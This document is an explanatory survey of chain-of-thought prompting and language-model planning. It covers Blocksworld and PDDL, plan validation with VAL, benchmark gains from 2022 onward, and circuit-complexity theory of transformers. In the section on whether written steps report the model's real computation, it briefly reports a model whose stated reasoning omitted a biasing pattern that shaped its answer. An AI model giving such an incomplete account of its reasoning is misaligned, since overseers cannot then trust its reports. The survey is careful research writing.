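# Long-horizon planning by language models and the debate over chain-of-thought prompting

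## What a planning problem is, and what it would mean for written steps to help

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its conventional programs, called classical planners, search for these sequences systematically. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People also ask them for plans. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether these models plan better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer or only appear to. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought.

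Whether language models appear able to plan depends heavily on the year of the test. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 small puzzles about moving blocks and delivering packages, and the model produced a correct plan about 12% of the time on average. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) gave much larger problems to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 245 of 360, while the best classical planner in the comparison solved 234. Neither number measures what the written steps contribute. Measuring that requires an exact definition of a plan and of when it counts as correct.

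### States, actions and valid plans

The usual small example is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A state is the full list of facts that are true at one moment. Suppose block B sits on block A, A and C sit on the table, and the hand is empty. Then B and C are "clear", meaning nothing is on top of them.

An action turns one state into another. Blocksworld has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put down the block in the hand, unstack a block from another block, and stack the block in the hand on another block. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it is possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end, and it need not describe the whole state. Here the goal is that A is on B and C is on A.

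Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. One file describes the domain, meaning the kinds of fact and the available actions, and another gives the objects, the starting state and the goal of a particular task. In PDDL the action of picking up a block looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (and (clear ?ob) (on-table ?ob) (arm-empty))
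  :effect (and (holding ?ob)
               (not (clear ?ob))
               (not (on-table ?ob))
               (not (arm-empty))))
```

The symbol `?ob` stands for any block. The effects marked `not` are the delete effects (facts that stop being true), and the remaining one is an add effect. If *s* is the set of facts true now, an action *a* can run when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is valid if every action can run in the state left by the previous one, and the last state contains every fact in the goal.

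The three-block problem comes from *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), which includes a correct six-action solution from GPT-4.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | B on A; A and C on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | Unstack B from A | A and C on the table; both clear; hand holds B |
| 2 | Put down B | A, B and C on the table; all clear; hand empty |
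| 3 | Pick up A | B and C on the table; both clear; hand holds A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up C | A on B; B on the table; A clear; hand holds C |
| 6 | Stack C on A | C on A; A on B; B on the table; C clear; hand empty |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. Picking up C and setting it down again first would bring the plan to eight actions, but it would still be valid. That is enough for satisficing planning, while optimal planning requires a shortest or lowest-cost plan, which Corrêa and colleagues call a fundamentally harder problem. They tested only satisficing planning, since a language model can't guarantee optimality anyway.

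A plan that begins "unstack B from A, pick up A" is invalid at its second step, because picking up A requires an empty hand and the hand still holds B. It still looks reasonable, and a human reader may silently supply the missing action. Valmeekam and colleagues complain that people often give plausible plans the benefit of the doubt in this way, and they use a program called VAL to judge plans instead.

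VAL follows the definition of validity literally. It starts from the initial state and checks the first action's preconditions. If they hold, it removes the delete effects, adds the add effects, and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it checks the goal. On the faulty plan, it would stop at "pick up A" and report the unmet condition, that the hand must be empty. Given only the first four rows of the table, every action would run, and VAL would report that C is not on A. According to *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), the program can also advise on repairs, but it identifies only the condition to make true, not which action might achieve it. Researchers call such a program a sound verifier because it accepts a proposed solution only if the solution is correct.

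Checking a plan takes one pass through it, but finding one can take far more work because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. With the hand empty, three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in about 59 million. A classical planner searches through sequences of actions and backtracks from dead ends. It is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A language model guarantees neither property, so experimenters translate its English plans into PDDL and check them with VAL. Valmeekam and colleagues counted an answer as wrong when they could not extract a plan from the model's text, so their scores measure formatting to some extent as well as planning.

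### How a language model writes a plan

A language model, as Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, define it, estimates a probability distribution over text. In practice the software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

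p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

This loop has no separate record of where the blocks are, so the model has to track their positions in the network's internal numbers or in the text itself. Each token the model writes becomes input for later tokens, so a sentence such as "the hand now holds B" remains available to it, whether or not the sentence is true.

A model's output depends heavily on the prompt, the text that the user supplies. A direct prompt for the three-block problem gives the rules, the starting facts and the goal, and asks for the plan alone, so the first words of the answer must already be the right first action. Experimenters often add a solved problem with its starting facts, goal and finished plan, which shows the model the format but none of the working.

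Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get a model to write out its working as well as its answer. In the version that Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the solved examples in the prompt show intermediate steps before each answer, and the model tends to imitate them. For Blocksworld, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote an example that gives, for every action, the state before it, why the action can run, and the state after it. A model that copies this pattern on the three-block problem first writes that B is clear, that B is on A and that the hand is empty. It then unstacks B and writes that the hand holds B and A is clear before it chooses the next action. With that written down, the model should be less likely to make the mistake of picking up A while the hand is full.

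Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then gave it the question and its text again, followed by a phrase to prompt the final answer. This prompt doesn't specify the form of the steps, so on the three-block problem the model may list states, sketch a strategy, or just restate the goal at length. Newer systems called reasoning models don't need such a phrase because their developers have trained them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

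### Long horizons, and planning as against execution

The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps it requires. A hundred separate sums do not make a long horizon, because an error in one does not affect the others, whereas one misplaced block in a stacking problem can make every later step fail. The Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, a widely used test set, have at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 actions. Corrêa and colleagues used problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand actions.

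*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes a long horizon from long context and long-term memory, which often go by the same name. A long horizon is a property of the task. Long context is a property of the model and refers to how many tokens it can take into account at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system around the model and concerns whether information from one step or session remains available later. These properties can occur separately. Software that keeps summarising progress can help a model with a short context work through a long task, though the summaries may omit an important detail, and a model with a huge context may still start every session with no information from earlier ones.

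They are also hard to separate in experiments. If a model wrote out the full state before each action in a thousand-step plan with 477 blocks, it would have to write nearly half a million facts, even at one fact per block. A failure might show only that the text exceeded the model's context. Chen and colleagues use the term "autonomy time" for the length of task, in hours of human work, that a system completes at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. This measure adds to the confusion because it describes a system, and the hours need not track the number of steps.

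Planning, which means choosing the actions, also differs from execution, which here means carrying out a procedure that someone already knows. The two are hard to separate in Blocksworld because a simple recipe always works: put every block on the table, then build each stack from the bottom up. Stechly and colleagues note that the result is never more than twice as long as the best plan. On the three-block problem, the recipe produces the six optimal actions. A model that follows it has to keep track of the blocks over many steps but has to do hardly any search. Corrêa and colleagues read the chains of thought that Gemini models wrote and found that they often used exactly this recipe. By contrast, in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid and can never pull them, one bad push can put the goal permanently out of reach.

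A valid Blocksworld plan is weak evidence that the model searched for it. If the prompt spells out a procedure and the model still fails, the model has failed to learn or execute that procedure, but this doesn't show how well it would have chosen actions for itself. In other methods, an outside program searches over partial solutions that the model proposes and chooses among them, so credit for a good plan is shared between the model and the program.

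### Four claims about written steps

"Writing out the steps helps the model plan" can mean at least four things, and people on both sides of the debate switch between these meanings.

Saying that written steps help can mean simply that they raise accuracy. Researchers can test this by giving the same model the same problems with and without the steps, then using VAL to count the valid plans. The problems should be new, because the model's training text may include published ones. The comparison should also include a prompt with solved examples but no working, because otherwise a gain from seeing the answer format would look like a gain from reasoning. A well-run comparison can show that the steps raise accuracy, but not why.

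A stronger claim is that the steps raise accuracy by carrying out a procedure, with the written state after each action determining what the model does next. The steps might instead help because more tokens allow more computation, regardless of their content, or because they help the model recall relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested both explanations on school mathematics problems, with the Google models LaMDA and PaLM. In one condition the model wrote a row of dots in place of the working, and in another it wrote the working only after the answer. Accuracy in both conditions was about the same as with a direct prompt, which rules out the simplest versions of these explanations for those models on those problems. It does not show that the models followed the method in the examples, and a result from Stechly and colleagues suggests that they need not. On a task of tracking coin flips,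 accuracy was 56% with no examples, 99% with examples of correct working, and 97% with examples of incorrect working. A more direct test would be to change "the hand holds B" to "the hand is empty" halfway through the three-block problem and see whether the model then picks up A.

Another claim is that the gain carries over to larger or differently worded problems. Researchers test this by varying size and wording while keeping the logic fixed. Stechly and colleagues showed models how to build stacks of two or three blocks and then asked for stacks of up to twenty. Others use obfuscation, replacing the meaningful names in a problem with unrelated words or random strings. This does not affect a classical planner, and it would not affect a model that relied only on the stated rules.

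A model's accuracy can fall on larger problems even if it knows the procedure. Suppose it gets one action in a hundred wrong, independently each time. It will produce a valid six-action plan 94% of the time (0.99⁶), but stacking twenty loose blocks takes 38 actions, and it will succeed at that only 68% of the time. Falling accuracy by itself therefore cannot show whether a model never learned the procedure or learned it but makes occasional errors. Stechly and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases using nested arithmetic. They gave five models all 118 single-digit sums that such a problem could require, and every model got every sum right. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the five, still failed on long expressions, so they concluded that it had not learned the procedure. That conclusion is a little hasty, because each step in a long expression also involves finding the innermost bracket and copying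 the rest without error, and the sums test neither.

The last claim is that the steps report the computation that produced the answer. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but that a full account of the computation remained an open question. They read 50 chains of thought that accompanied correct answers from LaMDA and found 48 of them sound. This is poor evidence for the claim, because a model that had computed its answer before writing the steps could also produce sound ones. Altering the steps shows whether the answer depends on them, but not whether they are complete, since something they don't mention may also have influenced the answer. To test for such omissions, experimenters introduce an influence and check whether the steps mention it. Stechly and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which the correct choice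 in every example was option A. The model became more likely to answer A, and its chain of thought did not mention the pattern.

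## The gains reported for chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and what the prompt adds today

Most of the evidence that written steps raise accuracy comes from arithmetic, and the earliest of it slightly predates the phrase "chain of thought". In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a language model that answers in one go does a fixed amount of computation, however hard the problem is. They had the model write intermediate results first, in a stretch of text called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, it writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86.

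Nye and colleagues trained models to use a scratchpad on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size the models learned to add, while models trained on the answers alone failed at every size. The scratchpad also helped without this training. Given four worked examples in its prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) evaluated 20.1% of new polynomials correctly with the scratchpad, against 8.8% when it answered directly. But when they trained a model on only 374 small tasks to predict the output of Python programs, it got 5% right with the scratchpad and 10% without.

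### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues dropped the training altogether. They wrote eight school word problems with worked solutions and put them in front of each new question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version of the example gives the answer, 11, and the chain-of-thought version first works out that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. These are the results on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems:

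| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |

The previous best score was 55%, from a GPT-3 that its developers had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. PaLM beat that score with eight examples in its prompt. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method only helps at around 100 billion parameters. That threshold is rough at best, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score with the method. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and often did worse than they did without steps.

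The gains were largest on problems that need several steps. On one set of multi-step problems, PaLM went from 42.2% to 94.7%, while on a set of one-step problems it stayed at 94.1%. The contrast is partly due to PaLM having little room to improve on the one-step problems. GPT-3, however, lost two points on them.

The gains were clearest on two toy tasks: joining the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya", and saying whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. Chain-of-thought prompting raised LaMDA's accuracy from 5.8% to 77.5% on the letters and from 49.0%, about chance, to 99.6% on the coins. With reasoning examples written separately by two other members of the team, coin accuracy was 77.5% and 71.4%. Accuracy also dropped on names and flip sequences longer than those in the examples.

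Only one task in "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" resembles planning. The model is given a request to a household robot and must list the actions to carry it out, such as finding an energy bar, picking it up, finding the user and putting it down. On 120 such requests, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's accuracy from 80.8% to 91.7%. But the reasoning in the example is about interpreting the request (the user wants food that isn't fruit, so the robot should fetch an energy bar), and the list of actions that follows needs hardly any search.

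### What the control conditions rule out

The previous section described two of the three control conditions, the dots and the steps after the answer. In the third, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 6.5% with answers only and 14.3% with full working. It scored 5.4% with the equation, 6.4% with dots and 6.1% with the working after the answer. The gaps between full working and the controls are small because LaMDA gained so little on GSM8K. The last-letter results are more convincing, with scores of 77.5% with working, 7.2% with dots and zero with the working after the answer.

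The equation condition shows that the steps do more on GSM8K than put the sum on paper. On a collection of easier problems, many needing only one or two steps, the equation alone produced about half the gain. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too hard to turn directly into an equation. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20, and LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. The translation is bad because the 20 is a number of minutes. The expression happens to equal 9, which is the right answer, so the model also got the arithmetic wrong.

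The dots are a weak test of whether extra tokens alone improve answers. Wei and colleagues used only as many dots as the equation had characters, far less text than a full worked solution, and the model had not been trained to use them. The result therefore rules out little more than a benefit from a short row of filler in a model without that training. The condition that put the steps after the answer is stronger evidence against the idea that the steps merely help the model recall knowledge, because only their position changed.

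### One phrase, and then a vote

Most of the gain did not depend on worked examples. Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, with no examples, and raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Eight worked examples raised it to 48.7% and 93.0%, while eight examples that gave only the answers raised it to 15.6% and 33.8%. The model could evidently do much of this arithmetic already, but needed a prompt that made it write out the steps.

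Accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen phrases on MultiArith, and accuracy with the nine that encouraged reasoning ranged from 45.7% to 78.7%. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, about the same as using no phrase.

Their results also showed early on that a weak baseline can inflate a reported gain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the phrase appeared to add 42 points, raising the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. When the experimenters changed the words they used to extract the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. The 42-point gain was therefore an artefact of the direct prompt. The original 12.7% is far below what guessing would score, so the model was probably failing to give a usable yes or no.

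Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, raised PaLM's score on GSM8K further, from 56.5% to 74.4%, by sampling. They had the model solve each problem 40 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most common final answer, ignoring the steps. The method relies on correct solutions agreeing more often than incorrect ones, since there are many ways to be wrong, and it takes 40 times as much computation.

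Voting doesn't transfer well to planning, because it needs problems with a single fixed answer. A Blocksworld problem can have many valid plans, so 40 correct attempts could produce 40 different ones. A better option is to run VAL on each attempt and keep one that passes.

### Worked examples with invalid logic

If the model learns a method from worked examples, examples with a nonsensical method should hurt its performance. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct working adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get the same answer.

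On 800 GSM8K questions, the model scored 15.4% when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid working, and 39.5% when the working was invalid. The paper's main claim is that invalid examples retain over 80% of the performance. They retain 73% of the gain over answers-only prompting, which seems the fairer comparison. On 196 questions, only one of the two prompts with working led to the right answer, and in 62 of those cases it was the prompt with invalid working.

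Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test with one model, Codex, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen because earlier language models did badly on them. On average, examples with invalid reasoning again worked almost as well as valid ones and better than examples that gave only answers, although the order varied by task. While preparing the invalid examples, they found that the published "valid" ones for at least three tasks already contained errors, including a claim that −61 × −3 = 123. Later models seem no more sensitive to invalid reasoning. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on GSM8K barely changed when the examples were invalid.

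These experiments corrupt only the steps in the examples, not those the model goes on to write, so they don't show that logic is irrelevant to why written steps help. Wang, Min and colleagues read the model's own working and found that it was sound in almost every case where the answer was right. The model had copied the examples' habit of working through the problem in order, but not their faulty reasoning, and had supplied the arithmetic from what it learned in training.

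Their other conditions support this reading. When they kept the logic but shuffled the order of the steps, accuracy fell to 23.1%. When the steps concerned different numbers and a different situation from the question, it fell to 11.0%, below the score with no steps at all. So the examples do show the model that its working should use the facts of the question and build on earlier steps. But the experiments undermine the belief that a model learns a new procedure from a handful of demonstrations. That gives reason to doubt that a planning method can be taught this way, though it leaves open whether models can use procedures they already know.

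### Where the gains lie

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, examined which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. They collected published results and recorded, for each model and task, the difference in accuracy between answering with a chain of thought and answering directly. They then ran their own comparison of 14 models on 20 datasets, using prompts without examples. In both the published results and their own, they found substantial gains on mathematics and formal logic and much smaller ones elsewhere.

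Their most striking result was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Direct answers were almost exactly as accurate as answers with steps, unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Because the equals sign may appear only in the response, this rule can't always be applied in advance. They attribute much of the gain from writing out steps to better execution of symbolic operations, and found that a conventional solver program executed those operations better still.

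Blocksworld is a formal planning problem, so reasoning steps ought to help. But the help that Sprague and colleagues identified is mainly with carrying out operations correctly, which in Blocksworld would mean tracking where the blocks are. Their finding provides little evidence about whether the steps help a model choose its moves.

On other tasks, writing out reasoning steps can lower accuracy. Kojima and colleagues saw GPT-3 drop from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In one of the errors they show, the model was asked what someone would need to get in shape. It reasoned sensibly about exercise, diet and sleep, but then chose three of the five options instead of one. When Wei and colleagues used worked examples, GPT-3's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 79.5% to 73.5%, although PaLM's rose slightly on the same questions.

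Newer models have the problem too. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined reasoning models on questions about what other people know or believe, and found that longer reasoning went with more failures. That correlation could arise because models write more when a question is hard. But limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, which suggests that some of the extra text contributed to them.

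### What the instruction adds today

In 2022, a model given a plain question usually just answered it. Many later models write out their working without being told to, so the instruction makes less difference. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured its effect on GSM8K with three small models from 2024. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question raised the accuracy of Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, from 83.8% to 86.1%, and that of Qwen2.5 from 88.6% to 90.9%. Llama 3.1, which sometimes gave an answer first and then wrote a justification for it, rose from 67.3% to 81.4%.

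Worked examples in the style of 2022 now lowered the scores of the first two models. Mathstral never scored above 74.2% with human-written examples, almost ten points below its score with none. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the drop to the effort of imitating an unfamiliar style and format. Format can also distort the scores themselves. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the expected notation, and 86.9% when the experimenters asked the model to restate its answer.

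A model may write out steps even when given only the bare question, so a small gain from a chain-of-thought prompt doesn't mean that the steps contribute little. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent such unprompted steps. They compared two kinds of direct answer. For a "requested" answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a "forced" answer, they also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off after at most 16 more tokens.

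Their most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, which they ran with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. The gains below are in percentage points, from "Let's think step by step":

| Test set | Requested answers longer than 16 tokens | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics, 398 questions) | 79% | 2.7 | 16.0 |
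| BIG-Bench Hard (100 questions) | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| GSM8K (100 questions) | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 |

On MATH-500, replacing "answer only" with "think step by step" raises accuracy by under three points, mostly because the model still writes out steps when told to give only the answer. The steps themselves add closer to 16 points. That figure is imperfect because measuring it involves starting the model's reply and cutting it short, which can disturb the output in other ways.

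Chain-of-thought prompting still helps some models. Ariel and colleagues also tested 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of up to 35 billion parameters. With the prompt, the third that benefited most scored an average of 69 points higher on GSM8K than when asked for only the answer. How often models wrote at length despite being told not to ranged from never to always, and a model that follows that restriction has a lot to gain from being prompted to reason step by step.

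The difference between the 2.7 points and PaLM's 39 also doesn't show a decline, because the test sets and baselines differ. Wei and colleagues used examples with answers only for their baseline. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples in front of GSM8K questions, the share of long answers from the open-weight models fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the 2022 baseline was close to a direct answer.

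The comparison is getting harder to make for the newest models, because the current flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and their developers no longer let users switch the reasoning off. Prompting techniques appear to matter less than this built-in reasoning. Preet and colleagues (2026), whose results Ariel and colleagues list, found only small gains from prompting techniques, whereas turning reasoning on added 2.1 to 12.7 points, depending on the model. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek advises against putting solved examples in the prompt because they consistently made the model's answers worse.

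## Why writing steps can extend what a model computes: the theory from 2023 on

Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores before anyone could explain precisely why. Since 2023, theorists have developed an explanation by studying which problems a language model could solve with the best possible parameters, and how that set of problems changes when the model can write steps before answering.

### A fixed number of layers per token

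Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gathers information for every position from earlier positions, and a small network then processes the result. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a longer prompt adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. The longest chain of operations that each depend on the previous one is the same length for ten tokens as for ten thousand.

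Each token a model writes extends its sequential computation. The top layer's output becomes a token, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass, and the computation continues from there. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the model's effective depth, which grows in proportion to the length of the chain of thought.

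Suppose five objects stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and the prompt gives a long list of swaps. These are the first four:

| Swap the objects in positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

If a model writes each new order in the right-hand column as it goes, every step is easy because it depends only on the last order written and the next swap. A list of a thousand swaps takes a thousand such steps.

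The sequence of swaps matters, so a model that must give the final order at once can't just count how often each swap occurs. Exchanging the first two swaps in the table, for example, would give C A B D E after two steps instead of B C A D E. The model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds. But each round needs the results of the previous one, and every doubling of the list adds another round, so for any fixed number of layers there is a list too long for this method. Whether some other method would work at every length is an open mathematical question, and most of the theorems below assume that none does.

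### The classes of problems

Theorists state these results using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through its gates from input to output. In the table, *n* is the length of the input, and the number of gates in every circuit grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

| Class | Problems in it |
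|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Solvable by circuits of fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | The same, with added majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible |
| NC¹ | Solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with log *n* |
| L | Solvable with working memory that grows with log *n* |
| P | Solvable in a time that grows polynomially |
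| PSPACE | Solvable with memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes |

Each class contains the ones above it. Theorists have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from P. Almost everyone in the field believes that it does.

A transformer that answers without writing steps can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its internal numbers have about log *n* bits of precision. With a fixed number of bits, it can solve only problems in AC⁰. The swap problem is one of the hardest in NC¹, so if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer can solve it at every length.

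### What written steps add

Feng and colleagues applied this reasoning to arithmetic expressions with brackets and to systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime so that every number would be a single token. They proved that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of fixed depth cannot answer all such problems directly unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. If the transformer writes out the usual intermediate steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic of any length and four are enough for the equations, and its width does not need to grow.

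Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into subproblems and solves each one from earlier answers. A standard example is finding the fewest letters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. A transformer of constant size can write out the subproblems in order and reach the answer, as long as their number grows only polynomially and each depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Feng and colleagues present this as covering decision-making in general, but that overstates what it shows about planning. If the subproblems are the possible states of the world, their number usually grows much faster than any polynomial, as the number of block arrangements does.

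In Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, the number of steps becomes a resource like time or memory. For *t* steps on an input of length *n*, their main result is

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*)

The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t* written steps. It includes everything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in *t* steps, and nothing that needs memory beyond about *t* + log *n*. For particular chain lengths this gives:

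| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Only problems in L |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, which includes the swap problem |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each written token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. The construction needs an idealised form of attention and a small change to how standard transformers rescale their internal numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result showing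 that transformers with ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion using circuits. They proved that *T* written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with *T* gates, because each step can look up the inputs of one gate and write its output. The result holds even with a fixed number of bits of precision, though the parameters may differ for each input length.

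They also showed why very short chains add almost nothing. If a chain has only about log *n* tokens, the number of possible chains is polynomial, so a shallow circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on a slightly more general version of the swap problem, in which each instruction can rearrange all five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from one to five. With the intermediate orders written out, the models solved the task. In a third condition, the researchers trained models to predict the intermediate orders but did not feed those predictions back in as input. These models also did badly, so the gain depended on the models being able to use what they had written, not merely on having more to learn from.

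This helps explain why Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots gave no benefit. Dots give a transformer more positions to work on in parallel, but their content is fixed in advance, so they carry no result from one pass to the next. So the content of the steps matters, though the theorems don't require it to be readable by people.

### How many steps a problem needs

The results above mostly show that a certain number of steps is enough. Proving that fewer would fail is harder, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few such lower bounds are known. One follows from the argument about short chains, which implies that any problem outside TC⁰ needs a chain that grows faster than log *n*.

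Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved stronger lower bounds on the number of steps for a simplified transformer in which each attention head looks at exactly one position. Deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, finding the median of a list, and computing the middle digit of a product all take steps in proportion to the length of the input. Deciding whether one point in a network is reachable from another takes steps roughly in proportion to the number of links.

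The proof for odd and even fixes some of the input digits so that every attention head attends only to those. If the chain is short, many digits can still be left free, and the model's answer no longer depends on them, even though changing any one of them changes the correct answer. The bound does not rest on an unproved assumption about complexity classes, but it covers only the hardest inputs of each length and only this type of attention. When Amiri and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 500 digits, the models succeeded if they wrote the running result at least every third digit or so.

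In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied average accuracy rather than accuracy on the hardest cases. They used only the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, because with all 120, a model could rule out half the possible answers by counting swaps. They argue that without a chain, no transformer can do better than guessing on long random lists of these rearrangements, regardless of training. This argument again assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

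Small transformers that wrote out the order after each rearrangement got every list of up to 128 rearrangements right. When He and colleagues replaced the written orders with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Transformers that had learned to work without a chain could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Since depth helps and large models have many more than eight layers, the theorems do not show that a large model would fail without a chain on a list of any realistic length.

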